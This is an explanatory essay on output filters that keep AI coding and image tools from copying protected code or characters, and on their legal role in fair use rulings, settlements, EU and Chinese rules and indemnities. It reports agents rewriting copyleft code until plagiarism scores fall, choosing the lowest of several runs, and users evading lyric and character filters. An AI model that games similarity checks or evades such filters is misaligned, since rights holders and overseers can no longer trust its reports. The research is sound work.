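A filter has to search its index quickly because suggestions appear while the programmer is typing. Ippolito and colleagues stored their index in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure made of a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a window, the software runs it through k hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a window, the software computes its k positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the index doesn't contain the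 window. If they are all 1, the index probably contains it, but other windows may have set the same bits.

A Bloom filter can therefore raise false alarms but never misses a window that it stores. After n windows, the chance of a false alarm on a new one is approximately:

p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per stored window and 7 hash functions, p is about 0.8%. That is far too high for a code filter, because a newly written function of 130 lexemes contains 66 windows, and each could falsely match. If the errors are independent, the filter would wrongly flag 42% of such functions. With 30 bits per window and 21 hash functions, p falls to about 1 in 1.8 million, and the filter would wrongly flag about 1 such function in 28,000. An index of ten billion windows would then need 37.5 gigabytes, which fits in a large server's memory.

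A Bloom filter is enough to block matching code, but it doesn't record where that code came from. A tool that shows the source needs a larger index that links each window of code to a file.

### What Copilot blocks and what it only reports

Copilot originally let users block matches or ignore them. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) began testing references, which list the repositories that contain the matching code and their licences. Users or their employers now choose between the settings "Block" and "Allow", and under "Allow" Copilot shows references. The choice doesn't apply to every product, as GitHub's *Application card* for agents explains:

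| Copilot product | Can block matches | Shows references |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions in an editor | Yes | After the user accepts the suggestion |
| Chat | Yes | With the answer |
| Cloud agent | No | In the session log |
| Command-line tool | No | Not listed among the products that do |
| Spark, which builds web apps | No | No |

Copilot's cloud agent works on a task in the background and then proposes its changes. It gained code referencing in February 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Even if an employer has chosen "Block", the agent can add code that matches public code, and a reviewer will learn about the match only by reading the log. GitHub's desktop app for directing agents runs on the command-line tool and has the same limitations as that tool.

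This gap will probably matter more as programmers move from accepting a few lines at a time to reviewing an agent's finished work. An agent may write thousands of lines in a session, so there are more chances for copied code to appear, and the programmer checks each line less closely.

For inline suggestions, Copilot doesn't check code that the user wrote or suggestions that the user changed. The index covers only public repositories on GitHub. GitHub updates the index every few months, so it can miss a function published last week.

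A programmer may not be able to tell from a reference which licence to follow. GitHub suggests testing the feature with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. In one sample log, the suggestion matches a file under the GPL and another with no detected licence. In a second log, similar code appears under the permissive MIT licence. Thousands of students have written nearly the same loop, so none of these licences is likely to bind somebody who accepts the suggestion.

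### Amazon's and Google's reference tools

Amazon Q Developer keeps a log of accepted suggestions that resemble public code. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each entry gives the licence, the source, the matching fragment and its place in the user's file. Both the free and paid plans let users suppress such suggestions. Kiro, Amazon's newer coding tool, has a similar log. Its *Code references* page describes an entry as information about the source the tool "used to generate a recommendation". That wording overstates what the log shows if the tool works by comparing text, because finding a similar file doesn't show that the model learned from it.

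Google Cloud says that Gemini Code Assist cites a source when a suggestion "directly quotes at length" from it. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* explains that the citation may include a licence and that users of the VS Code editor can block suggestions that match cited sources. "At length" is vaguer than Copilot's threshold of 65 lexemes, so customers can't tell which copies the tool should catch.

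If several web pages contain the same code, Google tries to cite a popular one, according to Google's *Generative Code Assistance*. A popular copy isn't always the original. A well-known project may have copied the code and dropped its copyright notice, and a programmer who followed that project's licence would credit the wrong people. Google leaves compliance with the licence to the user.

### How often assistants copy code

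The most detailed count of copying in everyday work comes from GitHub (2021), which examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made during an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. Software flagged every suggestion that shared at least 60 consecutive words with the training code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. An average line had ten words, so the threshold was about six lines.

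The software flagged 473 suggestions, and 185 remained after an engineer removed near-repeats. The engineer sorted 144 of those into repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and usual ways of doing common tasks. The other 41 were recitations, in the study's terminology. They made up about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that an employee used Copilot for Python.

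All 41 passages appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. Copilot recited code most often near the start of a file, when it had little of the user's own code to work from. The study would have missed the renamed copies described above, and its low rate applies to professional programmers using an early model. GitHub's current documentation states only that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, so the rate could be almost ten times that of the flagged suggestions in 2021.

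Xu and colleagues tested whether models could name the licence of code they reproduced. They first needed a standard for similarity so striking that it rules out independent creation. They asked a model called WizardCoder to complete 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 that it had never seen. The standard they settled on has four conditions:

- The original function's body has more than ten lines.
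- Its cyclomatic complexity, which rises with the number of branches in the code, is above 3.
- The generated text scores above 0.6 on at least one of three similarity measures, where 1 means identical.
- At least one comment is the same in both versions.

In the first experiment, 24 generated functions met the standard, and all 24 were copies of functions from the training data. A second round with new functions and another model produced 33 more, all also copied from the training data. Five experienced developers and three lawyers then compared the 33 pairs of generated and original functions without knowing where they came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32 of the pairs.

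The researchers then gave 14 models the opening of 4,187 widely copied functions and asked them to write the rest. When a result met the standard, they asked the model for the licence. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Strikingly similar functions | Correct licence | Correct licence, copyleft code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% | 2 of 5 |
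| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% | None produced |

Across all 14 models, only 2 of 25 answers about copyleft code were correct. The better results for permissive licences are less impressive than they look, because about 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the test were under Apache 2.0. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would have done about as well as GPT-4o, which got 85% of them right. Programmers shouldn't rely on a model to identify where its code comes from, and an external index is a much better source.

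Xu and colleagues suggest that StarCoder2 produced no copyleft copies because its developers had filtered the training data by each file's licence. The evidence for this is thin, since StarCoder2 produced only 13 similar functions, and at the other models' rate, fewer than one of these would have been under a copyleft licence on average.

### Current models and agents

All the models tested in *LiCoEval* are now old, but newer ones also memorise code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix real software bugs, after finding that leading models reproduced the official fixes almost word for word.

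*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested whether models memorise public repositories by giving them the first 40% of a block of code and counting a continuation as nearly verbatim if its similarity to the original reached 0.9. It concluded that they do. Claude Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests to reproduce source text, so some developers appear to have trained their models to decline. That safeguard probably helps little in everyday work, because few programmers ask for a verbatim copy.

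Agents can also write a whole program without seeing an existing version of it. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models written specifications for 186 programs, each based on a real GitHub repository. The agents worked offline, so they couldn't download the originals. The best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote programs that passed every hidden test 67.7% of the time. The tests check only how a program behaves, so they don't measure how much of the code an agent recalled from the original.

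There appears to be no public count like GitHub's of how often the assistants of 2026 copy code in everyday use, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the rate has risen or fallen.

### Approximate matching

Tools that universities use to detect plagiarism can recognise many altered copies. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) describe two in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of tokens that leaves out comments and the names programmers choose. It then finds runs of tokens that two programs share, ignores runs below a minimum length (12 tokens for Python), and reports how much of each program the remaining runs cover. MOSS computes short numerical fingerprints from overlapping pieces of each program and compares the two programs' fingerprints.

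If somebody renamed every variable in the 130-lexeme function and added a five-lexeme statement in the middle, an exact filter would probably find no match. If JPlag's tokens were the same as lexemes, JPlag would find two matching runs of 65. Together they cover 100% of the original and 96% of the copy (130 of 135 lexemes), an average of 98%.

The assistant Codeium also compares fingerprints. Its *Code Suggestion Attribution* points out that exact matching over 150 characters misses copies with extra comments or slightly changed names. Codeium hides matches to code with no licence or a non-permissive one, and lets customers decide about permissively licensed code. This policy suits companies that can add a notice but can't release their own source code.

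Approximate matching raises more false alarms, especially on boilerplate, the routine code that many programs need. If the matching ignores names, a loop that adds up prices looks the same as one that adds up temperatures. Even GitHub's 2021 search for exact matches found mostly boilerplate, and only 41 of its 185 distinct matches were recitations. Requiring a longer match would reduce these false alarms but miss shorter copies.

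Approximate matching does not catch a thorough rewrite either. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, released a new version under the MIT licence. The library had been under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, for twenty years. The maintainer said that an AI agent had helped rewrite it from scratch, and reported a JPlag similarity of at most 1.29% to the previous version. The original author objected that people who had seen the old code were still bound by its licence.

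Moumoula and colleagues tested how much one can conclude from such a score. They gave agents six copyleft programs and asked for a new version of each with a different architecture. Each agent could read the original, and it revised its version until the code passed a fixed set of tests or the agent stopped making progress. Of 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, and 34 of those also passed all the tests. Six scored below 5%. Unrelated programs scored up to 10.5% against each other, so a score of 1.29% could come from independent code or from a rewrite by an agent that had read every file.

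The score also varied widely between identical runs. Three attempts by the same agent to rewrite one program scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and program, the lowest of the three scores was 17.2% or less, so a company could run an agent several times and publish only the lowest score. Anyone relying on such a score would need to know how many attempts there were.

The researchers also looked for subtler traces, such as the same external libraries, unusual constants and setting names. The rewrites kept 45% of these details on average. But independent versions that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks shared 50%, because anyone who builds a face-swapping program needs similar libraries. The comparison is rough because there was only one independent version of each program. In this experiment, only the agents' session records showed that the agents had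 seen the originals.

### What a match proves

A match is evidence of copying, but it can be weak, and a coincidental match doesn't infringe copyright. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, WizardCoder sometimes generated code with a similarity of 1 to a function that wasn't in its training data. These were mostly short, simple functions that can be sensibly written in only a few ways.

Even when copying is proven, the copied code may contain nothing that copyright protects, as with the loop in the date function. A filter can't judge this, because it counts lexemes and doesn't assess why the programmer chose them. The author's licence may also allow the copying, as long as her notice stays with the code.

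Finding the right notice can take some work. A match on all thirty lines of the date function might lead to three repositories: the author's own, a project that pasted the function under the MIT licence without the author's name, and a GPL program that used it with credit. The files' dates and history would help identify the author, but Copilot's log gives only the addresses and licence names, so the programmer has to open each repository and check.

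## What filters change in law and in contracts

A filter that blocks the orange robot or a copied function can also strengthen the company's fair use defence, satisfy a court order and determine who pays if somebody sues a customer. But copyright owners can use the filter's records as evidence of what the company knew.

### Filters in the fair use rulings

Judge Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters when he ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) that training Claude was fair use. He assumed that the models had memorised the plaintiffs' books. But customers could reach the models only through software that checked requests and answers, and he credited that software with keeping infringing copies from users.

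He compared Anthropic's filters to the limits on Google Books, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* describes. Google showed at most three snippets for each search term, each about an eighth of a page, and repeating the search returned the same three. It permanently blocked one page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks, where one might be all a reader needed. The appeals court warned that revealing a continuous 16% of a book would raise "a very different question".

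An image generator has no equivalent of a snippet, because a single picture of the robot shows the whole character. Its filter therefore has to block the picture completely.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it couldn't rely on separate filtering software. Instead, it trained the models further to make them less likely to recite their training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), experts for both sides tested how much the models would recite. Neither expert could extract long passages, though the plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to reciting. Judge Chhabria relied on these results in analyzing the first, third and fourth fair use factors.

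The owner of the copyright in the first Harry Potter novel would have had much stronger evidence against Meta, because one Llama model could reproduce much of the book.

The Copyright Office thinks effective guardrails can help a developer on the first fair use factor as well as the third, because training may be more transformative if the finished product can't easily serve the purpose of the original works. How much they help on either factor depends on how well they work, which the office noted is often disputed.

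The developer has to prove fair use, so it needs evidence that its filter works. Image companies may struggle to provide it, since every model that Hoag and colleagues tested produced some recognisable characters, celebrities or logos. A judge could reasonably give these companies' filters much less weight than Anthropic's.

### Whether a filter undoes the copying

Copyright owners object that a filter hides copying without undoing it. The developer still copied their work for training, and the model may still contain it. US law gives owners the right to control copying, even if nobody sees the copy. A filter also makes it harder for owners to find out what a model has memorised, because they can test only the filtered product.

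The blocked output may be another copy. Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* notes that the plaintiffs didn't challenge the legality of text that Claude generated before filtering, so Alsup didn't rule on it. A company could argue that a picture deleted within moments doesn't last long enough to count as a copy. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in the 2008 case about remote video recorders, where data stayed in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds. The argument is weaker if the company keeps blocked pictures to improve its filter.

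Developers reply that copyright protects the market for a work, and that a copy nobody receives can't replace a sale. US courts accepted much of this reasoning under the third and fourth factors in *Google Books* and the two AI rulings. The reply is convincing when the harm is lost sales to people who would get a copy from the model if it had no filter. Accepting it also gives companies a reason to build better filters, and they would lose that reason if judges ignored everything that happens after training.

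However, the reply doesn't cover every harm. An output filter does nothing about books downloaded from a pirate library, and it doesn't reduce market dilution, since it lets the competing pictures through. It is also little help in Munich, where judges have treated lyrics memorised in a model's weights as an infringing copy.

The filter may need copies of protected works, such as reference pictures of the robot. Neither side in *Bartz* raised this issue. A developer would have a good fair use argument for copies used only to detect infringement, much like the company that stored student essays to detect plagiarism. The developer could also avoid the problem by asking studios to supply the pictures.

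### The guardrails agreement in Concord v. Anthropic

Companies can also promise a court to keep their filters. In October 2023, eight music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, listing 500 songs. They asked for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order before trial) requiring Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails and stop training future models on their lyrics.

The parties settled the guardrails request, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their agreement on 2 January 2025. The *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) contains three main duties:

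- Anthropic must keep its guardrails on current products and apply similar ones to new models.
- It may change the guardrails only if this doesn't make them materially less effective.
- If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or state that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in.

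The agreement sets no error rate and no method for measuring effectiveness. If the guardrails went from letting through one request in a hundred to two after an update, the parties could disagree about whether the change was material. The complaint procedure is probably more useful to the publishers, because it lets them report particular songs and get an answer.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*, Universal Music said the agreement was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims about outputs. The agreement states that it is not an admission of liability, and it left the dispute over training open. In March 2025, Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics before trial.

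Filters can narrow a lawsuit even without an agreement, as Stability's blocked prompts did in Getty's London case.

### Filtering duties in Europe and China

Many large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which commits them to limiting infringing outputs. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show this another way.

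The code's copyright chapter commits companies to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. This applies even if the developer supplies the model to another company that builds the product. Companies must also forbid infringing uses in their terms, though for open-source models a warning in the documentation is enough.

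Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Midjourney wasn't on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025.

Like the Concord agreement, the code sets no acceptable failure rate. A company with no safeguards would struggle to argue that it had complied, but a company whose filter catches most names and misses most descriptions might have. The code doesn't let an illustrator sue a company for breaking its promise. She would still need a copyright claim, although she could use the complaints procedure that signatories must offer.

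In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to use filters. The company ran a website called Tab, which generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman through another company's model. The operator had blocked the name "Ultraman" after the lawsuit began, but related words such as "Tiga", the name of one version of the hero, still produced pictures of him.

The court ordered the operator to improve measures such as keyword filtering until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. Blocking more names would therefore not be enough if descriptions of the character still produced such pictures. The judges also criticised the operator for having no complaints procedure and not warning users about infringement. They awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 yuan claimed. They refused to order the deletion of Ultraman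 pictures from the training data because the operator hadn't trained the model.

A later Ultraman case in Hangzhou concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures of the character, fine-tuned small add-on models on them and shared the results. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe and awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The judges considered how famous Ultraman was, how visibly the platform displayed the add-on models, and how it earned money from the service. They expected the platform to notice obvious infringement and take reasonable steps against it.

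These awards are tiny by American standards, so the orders to change the service probably mattered more to the companies than the money. Both rulings are easier to apply to Ultraman than to an illustrator's little-known robot character, which a platform has less reason to recognise.

### Knowledge, control and intent

Filters can create evidence against the companies that run them. In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed the music publishers' contributory infringement claim against Anthropic, partly because they hadn't adequately alleged that the company knew of any infringement by its users, as Loeb & Loeb reported. The publishers then rewrote the claim to rely on the guardrails, alleging that Anthropic had built them after finding lyrics in Claude's answers, that it received a notice each time a request triggered them, and that it had studied cases in which users got past them.

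Lee let the new claim proceed in October 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), she found that these allegations, if true, showed actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic denied them, but she didn't have to decide whether they were true at this stage.

The Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling five months later made such knowledge much less important for contributory liability, which now requires intent. Filter records could still affect damages. Suppose an image company read logs showing 40,000 blocked requests for the orange robot and 10,000 that succeeded after users removed its name, and did nothing. If a court found that the company itself made the pictures, the studio could argue that the infringement was wilful. If the court agreed, the maximum award for the robot would rise from $30,000 to $150,000.

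Vicarious liability depends on control and profit, so *Cox* leaves more of that risk in place. A filter is evidence of control because it shows the company can stop some outputs. In *Napster* in 2001, the Ninth Circuit said a company must use its power to police infringement "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability. But in 2007 the same court held that Google couldn't practically police infringing pictures on other people's websites, partly because its software couldn't compare every picture online with every copyrighted one. An image company only has to check its own output, and it can use vision models that didn't exist in 2007.

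A company's profit from infringement may be easier to show if its AI service charges by the amount of text. The publishers alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a customer requested lyrics through its paid programming interface and again when Claude returned them. Judge Lee let the claim proceed on this basis.

A company would gain little by switching off its filters to avoid appearing to have control. It would still be able to filter, and a studio could prove this by pointing to competitors that do. Without filters, the company would also produce more infringing pictures and have a weaker fair use defence. Under *Grokster*, the lack of a filter could support other evidence of intent, though it can't prove intent on its own.

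### Promises to cover customers

Many companies that sell AI tools to businesses offer an indemnity, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims and pay settlements or damages. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Adobe all announced such promises in 2023. The main conditions in their published terms from 2023 to 2025 were:

| Company | Condition on filters | Other main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
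| Microsoft | Customers must use the built-in filters and other safeguards | Deliberate infringement, and inputs the customer had no right to use |
| Google | No cover if customers disable, bypass or ignore filters or source citations | Output the customer knew or should have known was likely to infringe |
| OpenAI | No cover if customers disable, ignore or fail to use filters or citations | The same as Google's, plus output that the customer changed |
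| Adobe | None comparable, since the promise rests mainly on Firefly's training data | Customers' inputs and changes, and the way they use the picture |

The promises generally cover paid business products, not free chatbots. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also exclude trademark claims over how a customer uses the output in business. This matters for characters because many are trademarks as well as copyrighted works. A company that put the orange robot on its packaging could face both copyright and trademark claims and be covered only for the copyright claim.

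Microsoft's conditions are the most detailed. Developers who build products on its Azure OpenAI service must also instruct the model not to infringe and keep records of their tests. For code, they can set the filter to label matches instead of blocking them, but they must then follow the licences it cites. If the filter linked the date function to its author's repository, the developer would have to include the notice to keep the cover.

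GitHub's terms for business customers made its Copilot indemnity conditional on the "Block" setting. That condition is hard to apply to Copilot's cloud agent and command-line tool, which can't block matches. An employer that relies on the indemnity has reason to check whether its contract covers code that agents write.

These promises are most useful to customers who receive a copy by accident. A designer who types "friendly robot" and unknowingly gets the studio's character has a good chance of being covered, but one who types the character's name probably isn't, because she should have known that the picture might infringe. A company that wants to use famous characters therefore still needs a licence.

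An indemnity from an AI company doesn't make the output lawful. A studio can still sue the customer and ask a judge to stop a product from being sold, and the AI company's payment wouldn't put the product back on sale. Midjourney has instead warned users in its terms that it will recover its costs from anyone who knowingly infringes and causes it a loss.

### Sora 2 and the Disney licence

Filters also affect what an AI company and a studio can bargain over. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 and an app for sharing its videos on 30 September 2025, copyright owners had to opt out to keep their characters out. Users soon made videos of characters from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Rick and Morty* and *Dragon Ball Z*, and talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew.

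US copyright law protects characters even if their owners haven't objected in advance to copying. Europe's opt-out rule wouldn't have helped OpenAI either, because it covers copying for data mining, not giving users pictures of SpongeBob. CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) reported that Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said many of the cartoon videos would infringe and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

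OpenAI changed course within days. On 3 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in system Sora already used for real people's likenesses. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

Under the opt-out policy, OpenAI could offer a character until its owner objected, so it had little reason to pay for a license. Once OpenAI switched to blocking characters by default, studios could charge for permission to lift the block. But this works only if the filter is reliable, because users won't value an official Mickey Mouse much if they can get one by describing him.

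On 11 December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters to it for three years, including characters from Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. A day earlier, Disney had sent Google a letter demanding that it stop generating Disney's characters. Disney was also suing Midjourney and MiniMax at the time.

The partnership ended before anyone could tell how well such a licence works. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and the two companies began winding down their agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other developers could build into their products.

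Copyright doesn't appear to have been the main reason OpenAI decided to shut down Sora. OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would focus on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Sora had alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026), but OpenAI had already changed its policy on characters and signed a licence with one of the largest studios.

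The deal is still useful evidence for the studios suing Midjourney, because it shows at least one developer was willing to license characters for generated video. It is much weaker evidence of the price. Bloomberg reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licensing fee. A court would find it hard to turn those terms into a fee for one picture of one character.
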